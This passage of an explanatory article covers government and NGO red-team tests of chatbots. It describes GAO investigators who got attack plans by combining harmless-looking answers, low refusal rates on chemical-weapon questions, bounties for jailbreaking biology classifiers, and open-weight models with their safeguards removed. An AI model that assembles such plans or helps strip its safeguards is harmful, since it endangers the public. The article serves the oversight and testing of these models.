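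The models also differed. GAO tested Claude in the spring, and Anthropic had released several newer models by the time the October benchmark came out. Anthropic also says it has added protections since GAO's tests. Some of the difference in results may therefore be real improvement, but someone would have to repeat GAO's exercise on the two models that passed in October to find out how much.

### Consequences for the three tools

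The testers used public chatbots and downloadable models, not the vetted tiers of Daybreak or of Anthropic's verification programmes, so their results do not show whether those programmes admit the right people.

The results are also a poor test of the biology safeguards that bounty hunters attack. Tech Against Terrorism's October questions included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a single score for all subjects does not show whether somebody could find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's biology classifiers. The low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons in July is a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to bring chemistry back into their standing bounties.

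If the companies also wanted to pay for findings like the GAO's bomb plans, they could copy the GAO's format of a scenario, a time limit and experts who judge the finished plan. This would be more expensive to grade than a fixed list of questions, but it would reward anyone who combined several harmless-looking answers into something dangerous.

Internal red teams could use the same format themselves before each release. They would learn more if GAO privately shared its methods with them. In its letter to GAO, Anthropic asked for any further details that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

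GAO's tests also gave a small indication of how well companies monitor users. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether that was a safety measure or an error. A real attacker would already have had the plan. SpaceXAI said that it moderates different accounts differently, and that the paid US accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but payment is weak evidence of good intentions, since Boko Haram's AI units reportedly managed paid subscriptions too.

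Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing and is considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing. The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism has proposed a stricter rule, under which developers should not release a new model if it fails a common test. That rule would have kept 81 of the 134 models ranked in October off the market, some possibly because of one answer out of 627. It would also miss the most serious failures unless it covered altered copies, because an open-weight model could pass the test before release and circulate without its safeguards three days later. Tech Against Terrorism therefore also wants developers to test how hard each model's safeguards are to remove, and to publish the results.
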